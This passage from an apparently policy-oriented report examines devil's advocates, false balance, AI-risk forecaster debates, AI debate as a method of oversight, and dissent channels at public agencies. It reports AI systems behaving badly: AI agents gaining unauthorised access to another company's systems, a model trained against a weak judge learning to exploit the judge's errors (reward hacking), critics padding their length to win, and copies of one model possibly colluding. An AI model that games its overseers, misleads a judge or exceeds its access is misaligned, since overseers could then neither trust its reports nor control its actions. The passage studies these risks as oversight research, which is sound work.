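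Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had heard the devil's advocate mostly listed thoughts that supported their existing view, while sincere dissent prompted others to think more widely. An appointed critic can therefore leave people more attached to their first opinion, perhaps because they feel they have now considered the other side.

In a 2001 follow-up, Nemeth and colleagues measured the number and quality of the solutions that groups proposed. They also varied what groups knew about the devil's advocate's real opinion. Some groups knew that the advocate really held the assigned view, some knew that the advocate disagreed with it, and some did not know. Groups with a sincere dissenter did better than all three. If a laboratory assigns the compulsory brief to its best-known sceptic, the assignment itself may therefore weaken the sceptic's influence. The sceptic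 might have more effect by writing an unsolicited minority report.

Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that real disagreement stimulates people's own thinking and that nobody can properly argue with someone who is pretending. A simpler reason to respond more to a sincere critic is that a well-informed colleague's belief that the award should be high is itself evidence, even if the colleague makes the same arguments as an actor. Some of the difference that Nemeth found may therefore reflect good reasoning by the participants.

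Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, compared genuine dissent with appointed devil's advocates in a study of 201 employees and managers from businesses and public bodies. Working in groups of three, participants chose between alternatives and could then ask for more information. Groups whose members all started with the same preference tended to ask for material that supported it. Including someone who really preferred another option reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

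The two lines of research suggest that an appointed critic is usually better than none and a sincere one is better still. Their results do not contradict each other, because the management researchers measured the quality of plans, while Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions. Neither shows how often a critic would turn a bad government decision into a good one. A sensible rule would be for the laboratory to look first for a qualified person who already doubts the run, and to appoint someone to play the critic only if it finds nobody.

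### When one critic looks like half the experts

Giving an opposing brief as much space as the recommendation can also make experts look more divided than they are. Media researchers call this *false balance*. It is almost the opposite of the confusion effect, because the audience takes the conflict too seriously instead of ignoring it.

Dixon and Clarke (2013), in *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science*, gave 320 students news articles about the discredited claim that vaccines cause autism. Those who read an article presenting both positions were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think experts were divided.

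Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, found that presenting comments from opposing experts can distort people's perception of consensus even when they know how many experts hold each view. All participants saw a complete count of the experts on each side of a question, and some also read a comment from one expert on each side. The comments added no information about the numbers, but participants who read them perceived less agreement overall and distinguished less clearly between questions on which nearly all the experts agreed and questions that divided them. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even on questions where agreement was strong.

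Other experiments had more encouraging results. Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation*, found that giving climate contrarians and climate scientists an equal voice lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. Messages that stated the level of agreement, or explained the misleading technique, countered such effects. Imundo and Rapp (2022), in *When Fairness Is Flawed*, also found that a statement about the weight of expert opinion helped. It therefore seems worth stating how many experts support each side, preferably before the arguments and with an explanation of why the opposing case is included.

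Mistaking a pair of opposing briefs for an even split among experts could change a joint laboratory's vote. Suppose a poll of a hundred qualified outsiders would split evenly in 30 of 100 dangerous cases but only 5 of 100 safe ones. An even split would then raise the members' estimate of danger from 10 to 40 percent, well above the 25 percent at which they refuse a run. Any other result would lower it to about 7.6 percent. A rule that always requires an opposing brief puts one document on each side in every case, so members who make this mistake will refuse runs they should approve.

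The brief should therefore begin by stating that the rules required it, and then give the results of a poll. Respondents should answer privately before reading either document. Some should work outside the laboratory, since its staff may agree only because people who thought the danger was greater declined to join. The experiments on false balance mostly used questions on which the consensus was well founded, so any movement away from it counted as an error. If the laboratory's consensus is a result of who chose to work there, some movement away from it is an improvement.

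Given Nemeth's findings, this remedy has an unavoidable drawback. Labeling a brief as required by the rules helps members judge how many experts agree with it, but it also alerts them that the writer may be pretending, which makes them less likely to think hard about the argument. The writer could ease this problem by adding a personal estimate of the danger and stating whether the search found a test failure that others can reproduce, since such a failure would make the writer's sincerity matter little.

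### Sceptics and worried experts on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, tested what happens when both sides are sincere, well informed and have plenty of time. The two sides disagreed about whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined to include human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the study in April and May 2023 and published it in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, followed in 2025.

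The sceptical group had eleven members, nine of them *superforecasters*, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The worried group, also eleven people, consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side, during which each had to summarise the other's position. Moderators stepped in when an exchange turned combative.

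At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of catastrophe at 0.10 percent and the median worried participant put it at 25 percent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 percent. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the growing political response to AI as the reason.

Each group could list the other's best arguments fairly accurately, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. The sceptics doubted long chains of theoretical reasoning and thought that killing everyone would be very hard. The worried participants gave such reasoning more weight and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal to others. The groups' estimates were much closer when the question covered a wider range of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, with a median of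 30 percent among the sceptics and 40 percent among the worried group.

The sample was small, and the organisers had chosen the participants because they disagreed. Debate may work better on people who are undecided, as member governments often are. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint research with their opponents. About 34 percent reported a change of belief, 24 percent reported none and 41 percent said that it was complicated. Rosenberg and colleagues also measured only whether the experts persuaded each other, not whether a third party who listened to both sides would have made a better decision.

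### The questions behind the disagreement

The study's more useful product may be its list of *cruxes*, events that would change the participants' estimates if they happened. Participants and organisers proposed about 250 and turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all of which would have an answer by 2030. For each question, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely they would consider a catastrophe if it happened. The organisers then calculated what these answers implied about the likelihood of catastrophe if the event did not happen.

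The table gives the median answers for five of these questions, with the worried group's figure first and the sceptics' second. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar evaluator concludes that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1.0% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
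| A developer tries to disable or destroy a costly AI system that has sought power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.20% | 17.8% / 0.12% |
| AI is responsible for solving one of a set of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1.0% | 16.7% / 0.02% |

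The worried group and the sceptics would each learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves. If alignment researchers changed their minds, that would greatly reassure the worried group but would not change the median sceptic's view. In a joint laboratory, a critic from one school of thought may therefore be unable to persuade members who trust the other, however good the critic's work is.

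The question about METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, was the best at bringing the two sides together, but its answer would still narrow the gap very little. One pair near the middle of the range, a sceptic at 0.2 percent and a worried participant at 22.9 percent, were 22.7 points apart. If METR found the dangerous abilities, the worried participant would go up to 30.5 percent and the sceptic would hardly move, so the gap would grow to about 30 points. If it did not, the gap would shrink to about 19. The pair's combined forecast was a 22 percent chance that METR would find them, so on average the gap would narrow by only about one point.

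No question in the study came close to settling the dispute. On average, the most informative question removed about 5 percent as much uncertainty as knowing the final outcome would for the median worried participant, and about 10 percent as much for the median sceptic. Members who wait for two camps of experts to agree could therefore wait decades. It would be more practical to ask both sides, before a test, what result would change their advice about this particular run and by how much.

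Members should also check whether the disagreement affects their decision. Asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60 percent of humanity within some five-year period before 2100, the median sceptic said 1 percent and the median worried participant said 32 percent. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same at 1 percent as at 25 percent, since both are far too high. A government that would accept a risk of at most 0.1 percent would not need to resolve the disagreement, because both median estimates exceed that limit.

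### What has happened since

One of the events in the table appears to have happened. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Under the study's rules, a panel decides whether the event happened, and it would have to agree that prompts to an AI system had identified the key pieces of the proof.

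Neither group had expected this, though the sceptics had thought it twice as likely as the worried group had. Despite being a surprise, it is a poor crux, because by both groups' own forecasts it should hardly change their views on catastrophe. The median sceptic would go from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the median worried participant would end up at 20 percent, where that group already stood when the study finished.

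The question about METR remains open. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, found that some models could already copy themselves in simplified tests. Resolving the question also requires a finding that AI can acquire resources and evade shutdown, either in the real world or in close simulations.

The question about a developer disabling its own system is harder to judge. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident dominated the hearing described in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The study lists autonomous hacking as power-seeking behaviour, but the incident counts only if the developer then tried to disable or destroy the system responsible, and it is unclear whether pausing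 the system for repairs would qualify. Two sides that agree on a crux in advance can still disagree about whether it has occurred, so a laboratory would need to name a referee as well as a test.

A tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 participants, offers some evidence about which group forecasts better. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters from that larger tournament. In September 2025 the institute scored the first 38 questions to be settled. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that everyone had underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters most of all. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while experts gave it 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to what happened,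 and experts gave 24.6 percent.

The two groups were about equally accurate, however, over all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons. Participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risk. Member governments could reasonably trust the experts more about what the next system will be able to do, but they cannot use these scores to decide whose estimate of the risk of catastrophe to believe.

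## Experiments with AI systems arguing opposite sides before a less informed judge

Experiments with AI models can test whether hearing both sides brings a less informed judge closer to the truth, because the experimenter chooses questions with known answers. The forecasters' debate could not show this for a minister, since nobody yet knows which side was right about AI catastrophe. In the experiments, the models have some advantage over the judge, who is either a person without the relevant knowledge or a weaker AI model. The judge hears either one model argue for an answer (*consultancy*) or two models argue for opposite answers (*debate*), and the experimenter counts how often the judge is right.

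Most of this research is about how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. It also has a practical use, since a member state without AI specialists could have an AI system write its opposing brief. An official who asks a single system and then decides whether to accept its answer is judging what *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) calls a consultancy.

### How an AI debate works

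Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to train AI systems:

1. Two systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true, useful information.
5. One system's gain is the other's loss.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In its example, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They stop when neither can change the judge's mind. The exchange leaves out the beaches and most other considerations, but if both systems argue well, each has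 chosen its strongest line of argument, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they skipped.

A short debate can settle a question too large for the judge to check directly. Suppose one system claims to know how many prime numbers there are below a million. It must also say how many are in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and the opponent identifies which. They repeat this with the disputed half until, after about 20 rounds, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. Doubling the range adds only one round. Irving and colleagues proved that perfect debaters could use this approach to settle any question that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, however long the computer took.

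The debaters must not be able to fake the facts they reveal. For example, two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. In a small test, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing six of its pixels, which raised the accuracy of the judge, a simple classifier, from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

### When the judge cannot see the evidence

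*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues to the judge, as the standard comparison for debate. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same comparison for questions about science-fiction stories that the advisers could read and the judges could not. Advisers could quote the story, and software marked every quotation that matched the text, so judges could verify quotations but not the advisers' other claims. People answered 60 percent of the questions correctly without advice, 78 percent with one adviser and 88 percent with two opposing advisers. AI judges scored 48, 54 and 76 percent.

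Khan and colleagues also made the advisers more persuasive, mainly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the most convincing. AI judges became more accurate when both debaters improved in this way, but less accurate when a lone consultant did. A single adviser may therefore become more dangerous as it becomes more skilful, which is a good reason to add an opposing one.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate again beat consultancy. But when the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judges answer alone. When the debaters had a text that was hidden from the judges, the judges did best if they were allowed to read it. Khan and colleagues had found the same,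 with AI judges who read the story answering 92.5 percent of questions correctly. Officials who can read a laboratory's test results should probably do so before commissioning a debate about them.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline for debate, because the experimenter makes the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. The judge therefore can't learn anything from which side the consultant takes. Laboratory staff choose their own side and may usually be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases in which the adviser argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. On the hidden-text tasks, that answer was right 88 percent of the time, and judges were more accurate with this adviser alone than with an opponent added.

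The opponent helped when the adviser had chosen the wrong answer and did some harm when the adviser had chosen the right one. This could benefit members who lose three times as much by approving a dangerous run as by refusing a safe one, even if the total number of mistakes rises.

### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges in those experiments had no strong views about the stories. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources, and the judges could question them.

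Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2 to 70.1 percent, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4 to 60.0 percent. Most of debate's advantage came from the mainstream group. Mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 22.9 percent of sessions with a lone consultant, compared with 8.6 percent of debates. Among sceptics, final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

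The same data show that when one adviser changes someone's mind, this is only weak evidence that the adviser is right. When the consultant contradicted a judge's first answer, the judge switched 75 percent of the time if the consultant was right and 51 percent of the time if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

Rahman and colleagues also asked judges how confident they were and scored them by the squared gap between confidence and truth, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after a debate and 0.335 after a consultancy. Always saying 50 percent would score 0.25, so judges would have done better to ignore the consultant and claim no knowledge.

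In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and little-known scientific developments such as mirror-image life. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent with debate and fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent with consultancy.

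Some of that improvement may be a return to the average, because the debate group started below the 50 percent that guessing would give. The percentages imply about 92 judges in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the final gap of nine points could easily be chance, though it is in the same direction as the earlier results.

Carro and colleagues also combined several judges' verdicts on the same debate. Votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3 percent of the time, up from 45.8 percent before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0 to 62.2 percent. Member governments that have heard both sides might do as well by writing down their estimates separately as by talking until they agree.

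All these figures can be compared with the accuracy a judge would need to change the members' vote. The members start with a 10 percent estimate of danger and refuse a run if their estimate is above 25 percent. Suppose they ask a judge to hear a debate about the run, and the judge is equally accurate on dangerous and safe runs. A verdict of "dangerous" then changes their vote only if the judge is more than three times as likely to give it for a dangerous run as for a safe one, which requires an accuracy above 75 percent.

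| Questions | Judges | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers | Members' estimate after a debate judge says "dangerous" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories | People | 78% | 88% | 45% |
| Hidden stories | AI models | 54% | 76% | 26% |
| COVID-19 claims | People | 60% | 70% | 21% |
| Unfamiliar technology | People, singly | 49% | 58% | 13% |
| Unfamiliar technology | People, weighted vote | Not tested | 65% | 17% |

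Only the experiments with hidden stories exceed the 75 percent threshold, and in those a single adviser was enough for human judges to exceed it. In the study by Carro and colleagues, judges who were at least 85 percent confident after a debate were right 75 percent of the time, exactly at the threshold, but only about a quarter of judgments were that confident. A debate can improve people's judgment considerably without changing how the members vote.

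### When an AI critic helps an AI judge

A ministry might also use an AI model to read the briefs. Carro and colleagues found mixed results with AI judges that had no false belief planted in them. After reading a debate, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent and a small open model's fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The better models already answered most questions correctly without a debate, so they had little room to improve.

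Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examine more precisely when a critic is useful. One model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed with the solution and why. A weaker model then judged the solution. The critic helped in three of five pairings, including one in which Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, scores rose by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale that weights right and wrong solutions equally, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong solutions.

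In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the unsuccessful ones, the critic was no better at this than the judge, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but officials in a ministry might also check less after receiving a critic's report, because they feel that someone else has done the checking.

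A single critique produced nearly all the benefit, and rebuttals added no measurable improvement. In Krishna and Morgan's model, by contrast, a right of reply could restore full revelation of the experts' information. The critic was free to agree with the solution, so it was more like a red team than an advocate for the opposing side.

### Training advocates to win

Unlike those experiments, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a model specifically to win arguments. The model learned to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model's verdicts as its only reward. As training went on, its solutions received more approval but became less accurate, because the model was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes.

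They then also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it whenever the judge rejected a solution. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic and 77.3 percent when the researchers rewarded correct answers directly.

The critic had a word limit. In early runs without one, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but left less room for a good explanation. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably produces critics that exploit the judge by default. Dewatripont and Tirole's fee, which rewards an advocate when the decision goes its way, would give an AI critic the same incentive to exploit the judge. Members who paid for critics in this way would need to limit the length of briefs and check periodically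 whether the winning arguments had been right.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The proof by Irving and colleagues assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power and can therefore find any flaw that exists, but real debaters can't find every flaw. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither the opponent nor the judge could locate. They call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

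The dishonest debater does not need to know where the error is. The debater asserts a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong, then builds on that claim and repeats the process. If the answer is wrong, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about one in a thousand, so the argument almost certainly contains a false step, though every step looks plausible.

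Prime numbers provide a cleaner example. Suppose a very large number is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly test that it has factors, but no efficient method is known for finding them. The dishonest debater divides all the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. The opponent knows this is false but cannot say which range contains one.

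An honest argument can look just the same to the judge. If a sound argument has 200 steps, an opponent can always say that one of them is probably wrong. Suppose the laboratory's safety argument has 200 steps and the members' critic has time to check ten of them, chosen at random. If exactly one step is wrong, the critic has a 5 percent chance of finding it. If the critic finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.95, which lowers a 10 percent estimate of danger to 9.5 percent, about as much as the staff's recommendation did.

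This can happen even when a team writes its long, flawed argument in good faith. Requiring experts to spell everything out only partly solves the problem. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90 percent confident far more often than they can write an argument for that confidence that a layperson could check step by step. Experts' knowledge comes partly from having seen many similar cases.

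### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a form of debate in which the opponent no longer has to find the flaw in an argument. One system, the *prover*, gives an answer and breaks the argument for it into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, only has to say how likely the claims are to be true.

The prover then picks one claim, marks the estimator's probability for it as too high or too low, and breaks the claim into smaller ones. These steps repeat until a person can check a claim directly. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error for naming the right direction, and loses for naming the wrong one. Until the last step there is no human check, so the score depends on whether the estimator's new probabilities are consistent with its earlier ones.

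Suppose an argument needs ten claims to be true, exactly one is false, and neither system can identify it. The estimator reports that one claim is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a claim and argues that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, so its average gain is zero. The estimator can therefore reject the conclusion without locating the error, and the prover can't gain on average from the error because it can't locate it either.

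Suppose instead that all ten claims are true and the estimator gives the same probabilities. The honest prover gains 0.1 whichever claim it picks, but small doubts about each claim still add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The guarantee for honest provers therefore requires arguments to be *stable*, meaning that if each supporting claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, for some fairly small ρ.

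An argument that needs all ten claims has a ρ of 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a ρ of 4 for the claim that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. If any one of several safeguards could contain a system on its own, ρ is 1, because the conclusion fails only if every safeguard fails at once. Staff who expect this kind of scrutiny should prefer a safety argument with several sufficient safeguards to one that needs every claim in a long series to be true.

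For an argument that breaks down through *d* levels, the theorem gives these bounds:

honest prover's average score ≥ 1/ρ^(*d*+1)

any prover's average score ≤ (share of its answers that are correct)/ρ^(*d*+1) + a small error

The upper bound holds against an estimator that needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. Provers that are often wrong therefore score less than honest ones, and training should push them towards correct answers. But the reward for honesty can be very small. With three levels, it is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10.

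The theorem also assumes that the honest prover can answer every smaller claim that comes up and that the final human check is right. Each step can contain only a few claims, because the bound on the estimator's work grows about eightfold with every claim added. The definition of stability in an early version caused a mistake in the main theorem, which three later co-authors found and corrected. If the only available argument for a true conclusion is unstable, the method rejects the conclusion. This means refusing some safe training runs, which is the less serious mistake in the members' example.

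The result concerns what systems learn over many debates and does not guarantee that the judge decides any particular debate correctly. A minister could still use the idea by having the members' critic give a probability for each main step of the safety argument. The staff would then have to name the estimate they think is least accurate and run a test that bears on it. This would let the critic express a well-founded doubt without having to prove where the mistake is.

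### AI systems as authors of opposing briefs

AI advocates have some advantages over human ones. They reduce the effort of searching for information, and advocates in the formal models search too little when that effort is high. The same system can also argue both sides, so neither side has the better advocate. Unlike a human expert, an AI debater can be copied. Under Barnes and Christiano's rules for AI debates, a copy of the debater is saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent can later question that copy. The copy has no record of the debate since then, so it cannot reinterpret the statement to suit later arguments.

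A serious drawback of using two copies of one model is that they may make the same mistakes. If two systems err independently and each overlooks a certain flaw 30 percent of the time, both overlook it in 9 percent of cases. Two copies with the same blind spot both overlook it in 30 percent, and the judge then sees a lively debate that never mentions it. Carro and colleagues found something similar among AI judges. In seven-member panels made up of different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but it slightly lowered accuracy in panels of copies. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

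Copies of the same model could also share an interest. The debates in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) depend on the assumption that both debaters really oppose each other. This assumption is less safe when the question is whether to train a successor to the model writing the briefs, or when a developer asks its own model to review its risk report. Members could use models from several developers, though a rival developer may benefit if the training run is delayed.

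The largest uncertainty is whether the results carry over to questions like the members' own. Debate worked best when a text contained the answer and advisers could quote it, but no text describes the abilities of a system that nobody has trained yet, and expertise is more than access to a document. In all these experiments, somebody already knew the right answer. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* also raises the possibility that on some questions both sides' best arguments will be too complex for the judge, leaving a stalemate.

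For now, an AI critic is probably most useful for the parts of the staff's case that resemble the experiments. It could search test logs and code for passages that contradict the safety argument and quote them so that an official can look them up. It would need access to the laboratory's records, and a small member state would have to negotiate that access before joining.

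## The record of required dissent in legislatures, regulators and intelligence services

Public institutions have organised dissent for decades on questions where money, careers and sometimes lives were at stake. Unlike the experimenters in the previous sections, they seldom find out which side was right.

### Committees in the US House of Representatives

In the model by Ambrus, Azevedo and colleagues, a legislature uses like-minded committees and closed rules when lobbyists are mildly biased, and hostile committees and open rules only when the bias is large.

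Ambrus, Sándor and You (2012), in *Testing an Informational Theory of Legislation*, tested whether the US House of Representatives behaves this way. They could not observe the lobbyists, so they treated each bill's sponsor as the informed adviser. They used a score based on members' past votes, from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and measured a sponsor's bias as the distance between the sponsor's score and the majority leader's. The majority leader stood in for the whole House, and the committee chair stood in for the committee. The data covered 541 final votes on bills between January 2001 and January 2011.

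Most bills can go to only one committee, because only one deals with the subject. The most useful cases are therefore the 175 bills that the House referred to several committees, usually about three, before one took the lead. In 128 of them (73 percent), the lead committee was the one whose chair was closest to the sponsor. In the rest, the lead committee's chair was only slightly further from the sponsor than the closest chair. This fits the theory's prediction for sponsors whose bias is not too large.

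The evidence on closed rules is weaker. As the sponsor's bias grew over the range that contains most of the bills, the estimated chance of a restrictive rule fell from more than 90 percent to about 60 percent. But the effect shrank by about three-quarters, and was no longer statistically significant, when Ambrus and colleagues allowed for differences between committees and between Congresses. It was also insignificant when they used the Speaker's score instead of the majority leader's, or a different rating of members' politics.

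The preferred estimate omits those adjustments, because a committee tends to deal with similar sponsors throughout a Congress, which leaves little variation to compare. That is a fair explanation for the weak result, but it also means the data cannot separate the effect of a sponsor's bias from anything else that differs between committees. Party leaders who only wanted to protect their allies' bills from amendments would produce much the same pattern.

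The findings on committees have other explanations. House parliamentarians recommend a committee according to a bill's subject, and members may tend to sponsor bills on subjects handled by committees they agree with. The sponsor and the chair would then have similar views even if nobody had thought about how to get information from either.

The study's biggest gap for anyone considering an appointed critic is that it did not test the prediction about hostile committees. None of the bills referred to several committees had a sponsor with an extreme bias. The study also did not measure whether the House made better decisions when it followed the theory. It found that the House usually sends a bill to people who agree with its sponsor. Under the theory, this is efficient when biases are small, but a critic of Congress might call it capture, and the voting data are consistent with both interpretations.

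### Consumer advocates in utility cases

Many US states have a public office that argues for consumers when an electricity or gas company asks to raise its prices. A state commission hears the case much as a court would. The company presents its costs, and the advocate can demand documents, call its own witnesses and question the company's. Few of the other critics described in this section have such good access to the other side's evidence.

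Much of the argument is about the return on equity, the rate of profit the company's shareholders may earn on their investment. If they have invested $1 billion, each percentage point is worth $10 million a year. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller studied decisions on electricity prices and found that regulators allowed lower returns in states with a consumer advocate. This is rare statistical evidence that a permanent opponent can change official decisions.

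One weakness of the comparison is that states chose whether to create an advocate. Politicians who wanted lower bills might have created one and also appointed commissioners who were tough on utilities. Comparing the same state before and after it created the office helps, unless a change in political mood led to both the office and the appointments.

A lower return is not necessarily better. The right return is the lowest one at which investors will still provide the money the system needs, and nobody can observe it directly. If the commission sets the return too low, the company may invest too little, and customers may not notice for years. The American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate power, argues that utilities still outwit regulators and earn excessive returns. If so, the advocates have been right to seek lower returns but have not won large enough cuts.

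Its recommendations include better coordination among advocates and standard financial models for calculating the return. The standard models are probably more useful than more argument. If the commission chooses a midpoint between the two sides' figures, each side gains by exaggerating, as in the Hong Kong experiment. A standard model limits how much either side can exaggerate.

### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

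The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear power plants, lets its staff decide whether to object. *Chillin' at the NRC* (Lochbaum, 2015) describes two formal channels. Employees who review a draft document can refuse to concur with it. Employees who disagree with a position the agency has already taken can file a *differing professional opinion*. Normally a panel of three examines the opinion, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal to the agency's executive director. These employees often know the technical file as well as anyone, and they write because they believe what they are saying.

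NRC staff rarely use the second channel. A 2020 NRC poster charts the number of opinions filed each year on a scale that stops at 10. The agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year, according to *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal review of both channels.

The NRC has published the outcomes of some cases, including one about an inspection of the Columbia Generating Station, a nuclear plant in Washington State. The *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) examines the employee's claims one at a time. One claim was that the inspection report did not make clear who had discovered an organisational problem at the plant. The panel concluded from the report that the plant's operator had discovered it, and rejected the claim as unsubstantiated. A panel can settle such points with some confidence, but they have little to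 do with how likely an accident is.

Another case concerned the NRC's plan for closing a long-running safety issue about whether debris could block a reactor's emergency cooling after a pipe broke. The agency released the file, *DPO-2008-001* (2010), in June 2010. It contains memos from June and July 2009 and a statement about an appeal. A process this slow can still improve the regulation of plants that run for decades, but it would be of little use to governments that have to vote on a training run next month.

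Individual files do not show how often dissenters were right. In 2002 a panel had instructions from the NRC's executive director to review every differing view filed since 1994 and identify employees whose filings had made significant contributions without adequate recognition. Such a review is a good way to find successes that nobody has noticed. But it would miss any correct objections that managers had rejected and the agency still believed were wrong.

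Harrison's review defined a "viable" differing view as one that, under the right conditions, would substantially change a decision, a position or the basis for either. A dissent channel fails if the person with such a view stays silent, or if the process does not respond when they speak up. Suppose that in every dangerous case somebody at the joint laboratory knows a fact that should change the vote. If that person reports it half the time, and reviewers recognise its importance in half of those reports, the members will hear about it in only 25 of 100 dangerous cases. Even if there are no false alarms, hearing nothing lowers a 10 percent estimate of danger only to 7.7 percent.

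The two failures are also connected, because employees who see a colleague's objection handled badly are less likely to raise their own. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about the two channels. People who had filed objections worried mostly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided on them were mostly concerned with the staff time it took. Those interviewed largely agreed that the NRC would keep the channels even if they never changed a decision, because the agency values giving its staff a formal hearing. That is a reasonable way to treat employees, but it gives an outside decision-maker no reason to pay attention to the result.

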